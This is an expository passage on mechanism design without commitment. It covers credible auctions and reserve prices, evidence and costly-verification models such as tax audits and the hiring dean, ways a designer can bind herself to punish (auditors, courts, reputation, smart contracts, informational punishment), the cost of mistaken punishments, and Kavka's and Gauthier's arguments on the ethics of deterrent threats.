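In Doval and Skreta's model, the designer always carries out the current period's mechanism. Vartiainen's *Mechanism design without commitment* (2013) drops even this assumption. After learning a mechanism's result, the planner may replace the mechanism with another, then replace that one, and so on, at no cost. In Baliga and colleagues' model, the planner responds once to a single round of messages.

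Requiring that the planner never want to replace the mechanism with any other is often too strict. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an object. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, under standard conditions, any mechanism both would accept without a subsidy must sometimes prevent a trade that would benefit both. Whenever that happens, they will want a new mechanism, so no mechanism meets the requirement.

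Vartiainen applies the same test to the replacement mechanisms. A planner may not be tempted by a new mechanism if she knows she would abandon it too. A mechanism therefore has to withstand only the redesigns that she would keep. Vartiainen proves that, with finitely many types of participant, the planner always has a plan that meets this requirement, although what she does may have to depend on what she has already tried.

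The planner can still control how much each mechanism reveals. In a version of the bargaining problem, Vartiainen shows that this control is enough to achieve the best result possible with commitment. After the mechanism announces "no trade", the parties think it possible that both values are high, both are low, or the buyer's is high and the seller's is low. Trade would benefit them only in the last case. A new mechanism that captured this gain would have to prevent trade in the other two cases, and the parties could not commit to that.

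Vartiainen's *Auction Design Without Commitment* applies a similar approach to a seller who can hold another auction before handing over the object. Suppose three collectors value a stamp at 100, 70 and 40. In a sealed second-price auction, the seller sees the bid of 100 but is supposed to accept 70. She would rather invent a bid of 99 and charge that, and collectors who expect this will not bid what the stamp is worth to them.

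In an *English auction*, the price rises until only one bidder is left. If the bidding stops at 70, the seller learns only that the winner values the stamp at 70 or more. She could demand 90, but the winner can refuse and wait for her to come back down to 70, as in Coase's argument, so she can do no better than accept 70. Vartiainen proves that, if the seller's choice depends only on her current beliefs, she will keep to the terms only in versions of the English auction. In one version, common online, bidders enter a secret maximum and the winner pays roughly the second-highest. The site must not reveal the winner's maximum to the seller.

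*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes a related test by Akbarpour and Li, who call an auction *credible* if the seller cannot gain by breaking its rules in ways bidders would not detect. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) considers sellers who have private information and can manipulate the timing or the reserve price during the auction. First-price auctions pass Akbarpour and Li's original test but are not credible with these sellers, while the English auction is credible in both cases.

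### Auctions for unsold goods

Competition between buyers reduces the need for a reserve price. Suppose each buyer's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The table gives the seller's expected revenue from a single second-price auction with no reserve and with a reserve of 0.5, the best reserve if she can commit to it.

| Number of buyers | No reserve | Committed reserve of 0.5 |
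|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

*Sequentially Optimal Auctions* (McAfee and Vincent, 1997) studies a seller who can always offer an unsold object again. As the time between auctions shrinks to zero, her revenue falls to what she would earn with no reserve price. *Coasian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions* (Liu, Mierendorff and Shi, 2025) proves this for every *stationary* equilibrium, roughly one in which behaviour does not depend on irrelevant details of the past.

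Liu and colleagues (2019) also allow equilibria in which behavior depends on past play. Such equilibria could restore the full profit from commitment when there is one buyer, but not when there are several. A seller who refused to lower her reserve after a failed auction would earn nothing more, but she could still make money from an auction with no reserve because the remaining buyers would compete. This alternative makes her threat to keep the object less credible.

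Lowering the reserve gradually instead of dropping it at once gives the seller a larger share of the gain from trade, but the delay makes that gain smaller. In the example with values between 0 and 1, the benefit of a slight delay is proportional to 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), where *n* is the number of buyers, and the loss is proportional to (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)². With two buyers, the benefit exceeds the loss (1/6 against 1/9), so a falling reserve is worthwhile. With three, the loss is larger (1/8 against 1/12). Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more buyers, an immediate auction with no reserve is the best she can do for a wide range of distributions. It may not be the best if the number of buyers is uncertain.

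These models assume that the same buyers come back. Grant, Kajii and colleagues study a seller who faces new bidders in each auction, as on eBay. Her threat to turn down a low bid is partly credible because a higher bidder may arrive later. They find that her reserve is still too low for efficiency if she cannot commit to it, but can be too high if she can.

A seller's promise is also useless if bidders do not believe it. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (2023) finds that an auctioneer should announce a reserve price of zero if the bidder expects her to change it, even if she could keep to the price she announces.

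A seller can sometimes gain from a partial commitment. In *Pre-auction strategic communication* (2026), a seller asks two bidders about their values before deciding whether to hold an auction. If she can set a different reserve for each, a bidder who admits to a high value may face a higher reserve. If she commits to the same reserve for both, even without saying what it will be, high-value bidders are more willing to tell her the truth, and she holds the auction more often.

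The seller can also keep the reserve secret. *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) analyses a platform that compares the final bid with a secret reserve and, if the bid is too low, sends the seller and the highest bidder to negotiate. Suppose the reserve is 50 and two bidders value the object at 70 and 40. The bidding stops at 40, and the higher bidder then agrees to pay 50, as he would have in an auction with a committed reserve of 50. If negotiation always works this way, the seller earns the same amount under both systems. But the bidder has a reason to pay 50 rather than 41 only if he believes the seller would otherwise keep the object.

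## When can evidence and checking replace harsh threats?

In most of the mechanisms so far, participants can say whatever they like, so only the consequences keep them honest. If a mechanism requires evidence, however, a liar may be unable to produce it. For example, someone who falsely claims to own a house can't show the deed.

The designer must still decide how to treat people who show nothing. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, and buyers know that the seller has a certificate stating it. A seller with a 10 shows the certificate. Buyers conclude that a silent seller has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 does better to show the certificate too, and so on down the scale. Only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain. The buyers make no threats, since they just offer what they think the product is worth, as they would want to do anyway. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015),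 in *Evidence Games*, trace this argument to work by Grossman and Milgrom around 1981, and note that it depends on everyone knowing that the seller is informed. If some sellers have no certificate, others can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

### A professor who may be hiding a rejection letter

In an example from Hart and colleagues, a dean sets the salary of a professor who wants as much as possible. The dean wants to pay what the professor is worth, and her loss is the square of the difference between salary and worth. The professor may have a letter accepting or rejecting a recent paper, and can show or hide it but cannot forge one.

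| Professor's evidence | Share of professors | Value | Salary in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| acceptance letter | 25% | 90 | 90 |
| none | 50% | 60 | 50 |
| rejection letter | 25% | 30 | 50 |

Suppose the dean decides after seeing the evidence. She pays 90 for an acceptance letter. A professor with a rejection letter hides it, so a silent professor is twice as likely to have no letter as to have a rejection. The dean therefore pays (2 × 60 + 30)/3 = 50 for silence. Her average loss is 0.5 × 10² + 0.25 × 20² = 150.

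Now suppose she can commit to any salaries. She could make a harsh threat by paying 30 for a rejection letter and nothing for silence. Professors with rejection letters would show them, but the half of professors who have no letter would get 0 instead of 60. Her average loss would be 1,800. The most she could pay for silence without tempting anyone to hide a rejection letter is 30, and her average loss would then still be 450.

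She could instead pay 60 to professors who show either no letter or a rejection letter. That would be the right amount for professors who have no letter, but it would overpay those with a rejection by 30, for a loss of 225.

She cannot improve on 50. To see a rejection letter, she must pay its owner at least as much for showing it as for staying silent, but she wants to see it only so that she can pay the owner less. Her best choice is therefore to pay the same salary in both cases, and the best such salary is the 50 she would have chosen without commitment.

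Hart and colleagues prove that commitment adds nothing whenever four main assumptions hold:

- The participant wants the same thing, here a higher salary, whatever evidence he has.
- Whatever the designer believes, she has one ideal reward, and she likes a reward less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction.
- The participant can always show everything he has. If he can pass for a second type, and the second can pass for a third, he can pass for the third as well.
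- The whole truth has a slight advantage. People tell it when they have nothing to gain by hiding it, and there is a tiny chance that they tell it anyway.

The last assumption removes unwanted equilibria. Suppose a fifth of the professors with an acceptance letter also have a rejection letter, and these professors are worth only 42. In one equilibrium, nobody shows anything and everyone gets 60, because the dean would take an acceptance letter as a sign that its owner was hiding a rejection. If professors occasionally show all they have for no particular reason, she can no longer believe this, because a lone acceptance letter would then come from someone with nothing else to show.

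Hart and colleagues apply the result to a defendant's right to remain silent. In the United States, judges and juries may not hold a defendant's silence against him. In the model, a court that could commit to a rule in advance would do best to draw the same conclusions from silence as a court that could not, so they argue that the law should allow such conclusions. But the model considers only how closely the punishment fits the facts, and the right may have other purposes, such as protecting suspects from pressure to confess.

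If participants with different evidence want different things, commitment can become valuable again. Suppose half the professors have no letter, are worth 60 and want as much as possible. The other half have a rejection letter and are worth 30, but they want a salary as close as possible to 50, perhaps because higher pay brings duties they dislike. Without commitment, the professors with letters hide them, because showing a letter would get them 30, which is 20 away from their ideal, while silence gets them between 45 and 60. The dean therefore pays everyone 45, and her average loss is 225.

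With commitment, she can pay 30 for a rejection letter and 70 for silence. Both are 20 away from 50, so the professors with letters are willing to show them. Her only error is overpaying the others by 10, and her average loss falls to 50. But her threat to pay 70 for silence is not credible, because once a professor has stayed silent, she knows he is worth 60 and would rather pay him that. If the professors expect this, they hide their letters again.

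### Requests that the listener can only accept or refuse

Glazer and Rubinstein had earlier found that commitment adds nothing in some yes-or-no decisions. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), a speaker who always wants his request accepted chooses one piece of evidence, and a listener then accepts or refuses the request.

Suppose, for example, that a television producer wants a guest with strong views. Twenty per cent of the candidates are hawks, 20 per cent are doves, 30 per cent are pretenders who can talk like either, and 30 per cent know nothing and can only stay silent. Her best rule is to invite anyone who talks like a hawk or a dove. She then makes a mistake only with the pretenders.

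The producer would follow this rule after an interview if only half the pretenders talked like doves. An apparent dove would then be real with probability 0.20/0.35, or 4/7, and she would be happy to invite him. Pretenders are willing to split evenly because the rule gives them an invitation either way. If they all talked like doves, 60 per cent of apparent doves would be fakes, and she would not follow the rule.

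Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, with finitely many states, every optimal rule is credible in this sense. Roughly, suppose the listener would regret accepting some statement no matter how speakers with several equally good statements chose among them. Then a rule that accepted that statement less often would have been better, so the original rule was not optimal.

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), the speaker can say anything, but the listener can check only one of two facts. Suppose two witnesses have each named one of three possible times for a crime, and all nine combinations are equally likely. A judge wants to release the suspect only if the witnesses disagree. The defence lawyer knows what both witnesses said, but the judge has time to examine only one witness.

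The judge asks the lawyer what each witness said, tosses a coin to choose which one to examine, and releases the suspect if that witness confirms the lawyer's account. If the witnesses disagree, an honest lawyer always wins. If they agree, the lawyer has to misreport one of them and gets caught half the time. The witnesses agree in a third of cases, so the judge makes a mistake in one case out of six. Without the coin, her best rule would be wrong in two cases out of nine.

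The judge is also willing to follow this rule. Suppose each lawyer whose witnesses agree misreports exactly one of them, choosing among the four possible false accounts with equal probability. Any account of a disagreement is then true with probability 2/3. If the judge released the suspect without checking, she would be wrong a third of the time, and examining either witness would halve that risk. Since both witnesses are equally worth examining, she is willing to let the coin decide.

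This is weaker than full implementation, because there is also a babbling equilibrium. In that equilibrium, examining one witness doesn't tell the judge whether the other agreed, so she releases everyone and is wrong a third of the time.

A third possible response can also make commitment necessary. Glazer and Rubinstein give an abstract example, which we can restate using a bank. The bank can offer a large loan, a small loan or nothing, and every business prefers them in that order. Strong businesses, which are 40 per cent of applicants, should get a large loan, and weak ones a small loan. The bank gains 1 from a loan of the right size, loses 1 from a loan of the wrong size and gets 0 if it lends nothing. Every business can show basic accounts, but only a weak one can instead show a document proving that it is weak.

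If the bank can commit to a rule, its best one is to give a small loan to businesses that prove they are weak and refuse everyone else. Weak businesses then show the document, and the bank earns 0.6 on average. But the only businesses it then refuses are strong ones, and it would rather give those large loans. If applicants expect it to relent, weak businesses stop showing the document, and the bank can earn only 0.2. This example violates the second of the four assumptions above, because the bank likes giving a strong business a small loan less than giving it either a large loan or nothing.

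### Several departments and one post

*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the result to several participants. Suppose a dean has one post to give to department A or department B. A's candidate is worth 90, 60 or 30, with the same probabilities and evidence as in the professor example above. Everyone knows B's candidate is worth 55. If A shows nothing, the dean values its candidate at 50 and gives the post to B. If A proves its candidate is worth 90, A gets the post.

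The dean would also like to give A the post when its candidate is worth 60, but A then has no evidence to distinguish that candidate from one worth 30, and no promise from her can create any. Silence would show that the candidate is worth 60 only if A admitted it when its candidate was worth 30. A would admit this only if doing so won the post at least as often as silence did, and the dean least wants to hire a candidate worth 30.

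The proof assumes that the participants' private information is independent, that each can present all the evidence he has, and that the designer's payoff is a suitable weighted sum over participants. Some types may want the opposite of what others want, as when some employees want a task and others want to avoid it. There is also an equilibrium in which each participant's best strategy does not depend on what the others say, so they could speak in turn. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that a designer in this position would not pay for the power to bind herself. As with the judge, however, the result guarantees only that one equilibrium is as good as commitment, and others may be worse.

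### When the threat is to check

Sometimes participants have no evidence to show, but the designer can find out the truth at a cost, which economists call *costly verification*. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) traces the idea to a 1979 paper by Townsend about lenders who must pay to verify a borrower's returns. The designer may be quite willing to punish a liar she has caught, but it is less certain that she will pay to look for one.

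Suppose half of all taxpayers owe 10 and half owe nothing. Each taxpayer reports owing either 10 or zero, and an inspector can audit a report of zero at a cost of 4. An evader she catches pays 20 in all, including the tax. The inspector wants to collect as much as possible after paying for audits.

If she can commit, she announces that she will audit a share *a* of zero reports. Someone who owes 10 pays 10 if he is honest and 20*a* on average if he evades, so he is honest if *a* is at least one half. The honest payments bring in 0.5 × 10 = 5 per taxpayer. The other half of taxpayers report zero, and auditing half of them costs 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1, which leaves a yield of 4 per taxpayer. With fewer audits, everyone who owes 10 would evade, and she would collect less than 3.

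But the audits in this plan never find anything. An inspector who expects honesty would save the 4 and stop auditing. Taxpayers who foresaw this would all evade, and half of the zero reports would be false. An audit would then bring in 10 on average, so she would want to audit every report, and nobody would dare to evade. Without commitment, the only equilibrium is therefore one in which both sides are unpredictable:

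1. The inspector must be indifferent between auditing and not auditing. If a share *f* of zero reports are false, an audit brings in 20*f* and costs 4, so *f* is one fifth.
2. If a share *e* of those who owe money evade, there are *e*/2 false zero reports and 1/2 honest ones per taxpayer. The false share is *e*/(1 + *e*), which equals one fifth when *e* is one quarter.
3. Those who owe money must be indifferent too, so she still audits half of all zero reports.
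4. The audits now pay for themselves but earn nothing more. The yield is what honest taxpayers pay, 0.5 × 0.75 × 10 = 3.75.

The inspector loses only 0.25 per taxpayer, all of it spent on extra audits. Five eighths of taxpayers now report zero, up from half, so she spends 1.25 per taxpayer on audits instead of 1. Evaders gain nothing, because they pay 10 on average, just as honest taxpayers do.

Commitment matters more when audits are expensive. If an audit cost 12, an inspector with commitment could still collect 5 − 3 = 2 per taxpayer. Without commitment she would collect nothing, because an audit would bring in only 10 on average even if everyone evaded.

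### What a larger fine changes

Let *P* be the total that a caught evader pays. Taxpayers are indifferent when the audit rate is 10/*P*, and the inspector is indifferent when the share of false reports is 4/*P*. A larger fine therefore lowers both:

| Evader pays if caught | Zero reports audited | Those owing who evade | Yield with commitment | Yield without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 4.00 | 3.75 |
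| 40 | 25% | 11% | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| 100 | 10% | 4% | 4.80 | 4.79 |

The inspector audits less because fewer audits are now enough to deter the same taxpayer. Fewer people evade because each discovery pays for more audits, so the inspector is willing to audit even when a larger share of reports is honest.

The second effect disappears if the inspector does not benefit from the fine. Suppose the extra penalty is a prison sentence, and she counts only the 10 in recovered tax. She is then indifferent about auditing when 10*f* = 4, so two fifths of zero reports are false and two thirds of those who owe money evade. A longer prison sentence reduces the number of audits but leaves evasion at two thirds.

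Evasion rises further if she dislikes imposing the sentence. If each conviction lowers her payoff by 1, through prison expenses or regret, evasion reaches 80 per cent. If it lowers her payoff by more than 2, an audit is not worth its cost of 4 even when everyone evades, so she never audits and everyone evades. A harsher sentence can therefore increase evasion by making her less willing to audit. To avoid this, she would have to commit to auditing or hand the job to a tougher inspector.

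### Contracts for an auditor who may not audit

Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studies a principal who designs a whole contract knowing that she will later audit only if the audit is worth its cost. She buys from a producer who privately knows whether his costs are low or high. In the usual theory, she pays low-cost producers an extra amount, called an *information rent*, so that they do not claim high costs. She also orders less from high-cost producers, which makes such a claim less tempting.

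In Khalil's model, some producers lie, but they get no information rent, just as the evaders above gain nothing on average. The principal orders more from high-cost producers than she would if she knew their costs. This is probably because overpaying for a larger order costs her more, so she has more to recover from an audit. She is also more likely to audit than a principal who can commit. In the tax example, by contrast, where the fine is fixed, the audit rate for each zero report stays the same and only the number of such reports rises.

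The auditor may be a separate person who takes bribes. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, find that an auditor who is easy enough to corrupt can be useless to a principal who cannot commit. Even stiff penalties for fraud may then fail to make audits worthwhile, since the principal gains little from a penalty that a bribe can prevent.

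Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, makes the threat of an audit more credible by limiting what the principal learns. The producer reports to a mediator, who chooses a contract partly at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so she remains uncertain enough to find an audit worthwhile. Similarly, the seller in Doval and Skreta's model keeps her price high because she does not see the buyer's report.

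### Checking when there are no fines

A designer who gives something away may be able to punish only by withholding it. Suppose department B's candidate is worth 50, and department A's is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20. The departments have no evidence, but the dean can pay 10 to learn the value of A's candidate.

If the dean can commit, she gives the post to B unless A claims 100, and she checks every such claim. If department A is weak, it gains nothing by lying, so it tells the truth. The dean gets 100 − 10 = 90 half the time and 50 otherwise, or 70 on average. This is a simple case of the rule that Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman found to be optimal in 2014. Under that rule, one favoured participant gets the good unless someone else claims a value above a threshold, in which case the principal checks the highest claim before awarding the good.

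If the dean cannot commit to checking, she will skip the check whenever she trusts A's claims. A weak department loses nothing if it is caught in a false claim, so it would always claim 100 unless she checked every time. She will check every time only if at least a third of the claims are false, so weak departments must lie at least half the time. She then gets at most 67.5 on average.

Unlike the dean in the evidence example, this one would benefit from commitment. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a designer can find the best rule for some checking problems by solving a related evidence problem, but they warn that commitment may matter in the checking problem even when it doesn't in the evidence problem. It matters here because the dean has to pay for proof that A would supply in the evidence problem, and she would rather not when she already believes what A says.

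Recent work on verification still mostly makes the checks part of the rules. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025), a principal commits to a policy for inspecting an agent's proposals. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) considers audits after the designer has handed out the goods. She can punish liars only to a limited extent and does not know how likely different valuations are. *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers* (2026) studies claims that arrive over time and form a queue, where every check uses up some of the value the mechanism is meant to create.

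In *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, claimants must spend something to support their claims on a bankrupt estate, and the paper looks for division rules that make honest claims worthwhile. An unavoidable cost deters false claims without anyone having to decide whether to impose it.

*Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) studies checking without a prior commitment to check. A sender chooses what public information to release about a proposal, and each receiver then decides whether to pay to learn the truth before accepting or rejecting it. Suppose a receiver gains 0.5 from accepting a good proposal and loses 0.5 from accepting a bad one. If she thinks it is good with probability 60 per cent, a check saves her 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 on average. At 90 per cent, it saves only 0.05. If a check costs 0.1, she checks in the first case but not the second. The sender can therefore avoid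 a check by making her 90 per cent sure that the proposal is good. Because she understands how he chose the information, he can do this only if nine out of ten proposals presented this way are good.

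## Can the designer bind herself to punish, and should she?

Most of the designs so far replace a threat the designer would not carry out with one she would. She could instead keep the harsh punishment and give up her power to cancel it. The tax inspector, for example, collected more when she could bind herself to audit.

### Hiring someone to punish

Schelling suggested handing a threat to an agent who has a reason to carry it out. Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee applied this idea to tax audits in 1989. In the earlier tax example with audits that cost 4 each, suppose the government pays an outside auditor 4.10 per audit, for up to half of the zero reports. She earns 0.10 on each audit, so she carries them all out even though she expects to find nothing. Taxpayers who know about her contract pay what they owe. The government's yield is 3.975 per taxpayer, compared with 3.75 if it decides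 for itself when to audit.

The contract has to be public and hard to cancel. Once the reports are in, the government could offer the auditor 0.20 to skip an audit that will find nothing. Both would gain, but taxpayers who expect such deals will evade tax again.

A designer can also delegate punishment to someone who is willing to carry it out. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, notes that theorists of conflict consider replacing a reluctant defender with people known to be eager to punish the offence, or with machines that retaliate automatically. An eager punisher is harder to buy off than a paid one. But he may act on weak evidence, and if the designer keeps the right to overrule him, she has not bound herself to punish.

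### Courts that enforce unwanted threats

Governments often rely on judges to enforce their promises. Hamilton and Slutsky (2012), in *Judicial Review and the Power of the Executive and Legislative Branches*, argue that strong courts can make a government more powerful, because people believe its threats.

In a small version of their model, there are two citizens, and one is more able than the other. The government wants to tax the abler one for the other's benefit but does not know which is which. If both claim to be less able, it knows that one of them is lying. It cannot tell them apart, so it can only give both the same income target and let them keep what they earn. Suppose the abler citizen gets 10 from his own favourite target and 8 from the lower target that suits the other citizen best. How far the government can tax him depends on the court:

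- With no independent court, the government picks whatever target it likes after the reports. If it chooses a compromise worth 9 to the abler citizen, he will lie whenever an honest report would leave him with less than 9.
- If the court acts only on complaints, the government can promise the lower target in advance. The honest citizen would sue if it chose any other. A lie is now worth only 8, so the government can tax the abler citizen down to 8.
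- If the court enforces the rules even when nobody complains, the government can threaten both citizens with an exhausting target that leaves a liar worse off than any tax would.

Hamilton and Slutsky find that a government with the last kind of court can achieve any outcome it could achieve if it knew everyone's ability. A court that acts only on complaints cannot enforce the exhausting target, because both citizens would prefer that the government drop it. Barring liars from suing does not change how much the government can redistribute.

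The judges must therefore be willing to impose a punishment that the government and both citizens would rather avoid. Hamilton and Slutsky leave open who would make the judges impose it. They cite the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who suggested that a society needs at least a circle of guardians, in which someone else monitors each guardian.

### Reputation and patience

A designer who faces many similar cases may punish now so that people believe her next time. The buyer who threatens to close her production line after a shoddy delivery gets 1 if she closes it and 3 if she doesn't. Suppose she meets a new supplier each time, and every supplier knows how she treated the earlier ones. If she has always closed the line, they deliver good parts and she gets 5. If she has ever relented, they deliver shoddy parts and she gets 3.

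Let δ be the value she puts today on a gain of 1 at the next delivery. Her reputation is worth 2 at every future delivery, or 2δ/(1 − δ) in all. This is at least 2 if δ is at least one half. More generally, if punishing costs *c* and a reputation for it is worth *b* in each later case, she is willing to punish when

> δ ≥ *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If closing the line cost her 18, she would need a δ of at least 0.9.

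A designer who may never face another case has a lower δ. Solomon had one dispute, and carrying out his threat would have killed a child. The argument also fails if everyone knows which delivery will be the last. The buyer will not close the line then, so the last supplier delivers shoddy parts whatever the buyer did before. The buyer therefore has no reason to close the line at the delivery before that, and so on back to the first. Even a patient buyer gains nothing by closing the line if suppliers expect her to relent however often she has closed it.

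### How much commitment is enough?

Reputation, laws and the embarrassment of breaking a promise usually discourage a government from going back on its word, but don't prevent it. Barthélemy and Mengus (2024), in *Time-consistent implementation in macroeconomic games*, calculate how strong this deterrent has to be. In their model, a government announces how it would respond to anything the public might do, the public acts, and the government then responds. If it departs from its announcement, it incurs a loss κ.

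For each action *x* that it wants to prevent, the government looks for a response *y* that would make people regret choosing *x*. That response gives it *w*(*x*, *y*), while its best response at that point, *y*\*, would give it *w*(*x*, *y*\*). The difference is what it sacrifices by keeping its word. It needs enough commitment for the hardest case:

> ρ = the largest, over all unwanted actions *x*, of the smallest sacrifice *w*(*x*, *y*\*) − *w*(*x*, *y*) that deters *x*.

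If κ is greater than ρ, but not if it is smaller, the government can ensure that the only equilibrium outcome is the best one it can credibly sustain.

The same calculation for the buyer gives a ρ of 2, the cost of closing the line. Suppose she could instead close it for a fraction *s* of the time. A supplier of shoddy parts would then get 4 − 4*s*. If *s* is above one half, this is less than the 2 he gets from good parts. Closing the line just over half the time costs her just over 1, so the milder response nearly halves the commitment she needs.

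If people can also adjust their behaviour in small steps, ρ is often zero. Barthélemy and Mengus show this with Farhi and Tirole's model of bank bailouts. In a crisis, the central bank can help banks by lowering the interest rate. The rate here is what a lender gets back for each 1 lent, so a rate of 1 means no subsidy. Banks hold just enough cash to survive a crisis at the rate they expect. If they expect a rate of 0.80 and can borrow against half of what they reinvest, they need cash equal to 37.5 per cent of their investment. Once they hold that amount, the central bank does best to set 0.80, so the expectation of a bailout is self-fulfilling. Expectations of many other rates below 1 can be self-fulfilling in the same way.

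Few would believe a central bank that promised never to bail anyone out. It can instead announce that if banks hold 37.5 per cent in cash, as they would want to at a rate of 0.80, it will set 0.81. At 0.81 each bank would want to hold 38.3 per cent, so 37.5 per cent is no longer an equilibrium. If the central bank makes a similar announcement for every rate below 1, the only equilibrium is the one without a bailout. It never has to set a rate far from the one it would prefer, so almost any κ is enough.

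This result depends on the central bank reading expectations accurately and on banks reacting to tiny changes. Barthélemy and Mengus warn that it may not hold with imperfect information or fixed costs. Repeated play can also increase the commitment a government needs. The government has a reason to break its word if people will coordinate on a better outcome next time after a broken promise than after a kept one.

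### Punishment by program

A program that nobody can alter, such as the smart contract that burns a disputed payment, makes κ effectively infinite. The threat deters only if participants know about the program before they act and cannot agree to avoid the punishment before the program imposes it. A program that holds the money from the start meets the second condition better than one that has to collect it. If someone can still change the code, participants must again judge whether that person will do so.

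The program also responds only to the messages it receives. A judge might notice that a claimant had misunderstood a deadline, but the program could detect this only if its author had anticipated it.

### Punishment by information

Balzer and Schneider (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, propose an automatic punishment that takes nothing from anyone and deters people from refusing to take part in a mechanism. Examples of refusal are a litigant who rejects a settlement and goes to trial, or a firm that rejects a common standard and competes.

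In their example, an incumbent firm knows which of two technologies customers want, and an entrant does not. Suppose, for illustration, that the entrant would earn 2 by competing without this knowledge, because it would choose a technology between the two. If it knew, it would copy the right technology, and fierce competition would reduce its profit to 0. An agreement between the firms must normally give the entrant at least 2. But if refusing would reveal the incumbent's knowledge to it, the entrant will accept anything above 0.

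The entrant cannot protect itself by promising to ignore the news, because if the incumbent believed that promise and acted on it, the entrant would gain by looking. The entrant's profit disappears when each firm does what is best for itself, so nobody has to want to hurt the entrant.

Balzer and Schneider prove that with such a device, a designer can restrict attention to mechanisms that everyone accepts, if she can reproduce the result of a refusal inside the mechanism for at least some reports. The device does not change participants' reasons to report honestly once they have joined, so it cannot replace a fine for false reports.

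Someone still has to release the information. Suppose the incumbent can decide whether to do so after the entrant refuses. If the entrant took silence to mean that customers wanted the first technology, an incumbent that knew they wanted the second would stay silent and gain from the mistake. Whatever the entrant infers from silence, at least one type of incumbent prefers silence to disclosure, so the threat to disclose is not credible. A firm could commit itself by giving the information to a lawyer with instructions to release it if talks fail. Balzer and Schneider find that prior commitment to a particular disclosure is unnecessary under some conditions. The main ones are that whoever discloses would want others to hold the same beliefs whatever the truth is, and would not do strictly better by proving the truth.

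### What mistakes cost

In the standard theory, nobody suffers an off-path punishment, so its size does not matter. In practice, a participant may press the wrong button, a witness may accuse an honest person, or an enemy may trigger the punishment on purpose. If the designer discovers the error, she can cancel the punishment only if she has not bound herself to carry it out.

Suppose a punishment does damage *D* and strikes by mistake in a share *e* of cases. The expected harm is *eD* per case. Compare a harsh punishment that deters every lie with a milder one that does damage *d* and leaves a share *m* of cases in which someone lies, at a cost of *L* each time. If we ignore the harm to liars, the milder punishment is better when

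> *eD* > *ed* + *mL*, or *e* > *mL* / (*D* − *d*).

If *D* is 1,000, *d* is 10, *m* is 5 per cent and *L* is 20, the milder punishment is better when mistakes happen in more than about one case in a thousand.

| Share of cases with a mistaken punishment | Expected cost, harsh punishment | Expected cost, milder punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 10.00 | 1.10 |
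| 5% | 50.00 | 1.50 |

Mistakes also weaken deterrence. Suppose a liar is punished with probability *p* and an honest person with probability *e*. Lying then increases the risk of punishment by *p* − *e*, so the penalty must exceed *g*/(*p* − *e*) to deter someone who would gain *g* from a lie. If *g* is 8, *p* is 90 per cent and *e* is 10 per cent, the penalty must exceed 10, and an honest person expects to lose more than 1. If *e* rises to 30 per cent, the penalty must exceed about 13.3, and an honest person expects to lose more than 4.

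*e* also does not stay fixed when someone wants to cause the damage. Suppose an enemy can pay 5 to trigger the punishment and gains a tenth of whatever the victim loses. He will trigger it whenever the damage is more than 50, so he would always trigger the harsh punishment in the table and never the milder one. A designer who expects such attacks has a reason to keep both the damage and the number of ways to cause it small. Gavan and Penta's limit on what *k* deviating participants can bring about serves the same purpose.

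### Is it wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do?

A designer might object to binding herself even if mistakes were very rare, because she would be arranging to do something wrong. Most of the philosophical debate on this question is about nuclear weapons. Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliating after deterrence had failed would kill millions of innocent people and would plainly be wrong.

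Kavka's three paradoxes concern cases that meet strict conditions. The defender must be likely to need a real intention to harm innocent people, because a bluff would probably fail. That intention must be very likely to deter the offence. Both the offence and the retaliation must be very harmful, and the retaliation must do at most about as much harm as the offence. The defender must also have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if the offence occurs.

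The defender is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts what Kavka calls the *wrongful intentions principle*, that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. The principle is plausible, since we think badly of a would-be murderer even if his victim dies of a heart attack first. The philosopher Anthony Kenny used it to condemn nuclear deterrence. Kavka replies that someone who forms an intention in order to deter may have no desire to act on it, and that if the deterrence works, the occasion to act never comes. The intention's effect on other people must therefore also be considered in judging it.

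The next paradox is that a rational and good person cannot form this intention. She knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, so she cannot sincerely plan to do it. The third is that she may therefore have a duty to make herself worse, for example by trying to become someone who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives. She could avoid this by leaving retaliation to a machine or a vengeful deputy, but she would still be accepting a risk that innocent people will die. Kavka's argument holds only if that risk is small, so it does not justify a device that often goes off by mistake.

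The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if a threat is rational to make, it is also rational to carry out when it fails. He withdrew this defence in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he compared threats with assurances, such as a farmer's promise to help with a neighbour's harvest if the neighbour first helps with his. After keeping this promise, the farmer is still better off than if he had never made it. Someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if she had never made it, so she cannot defend the act in the same way.

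He then tried to defend a *policy* of making threats. A firm that always retaliates against price cuts may lose money in one case and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. He excluded "apocalyptic" threats, which would require the threatener to bring disaster on herself if they failed, because that disaster would outweigh anything the policy could gain.

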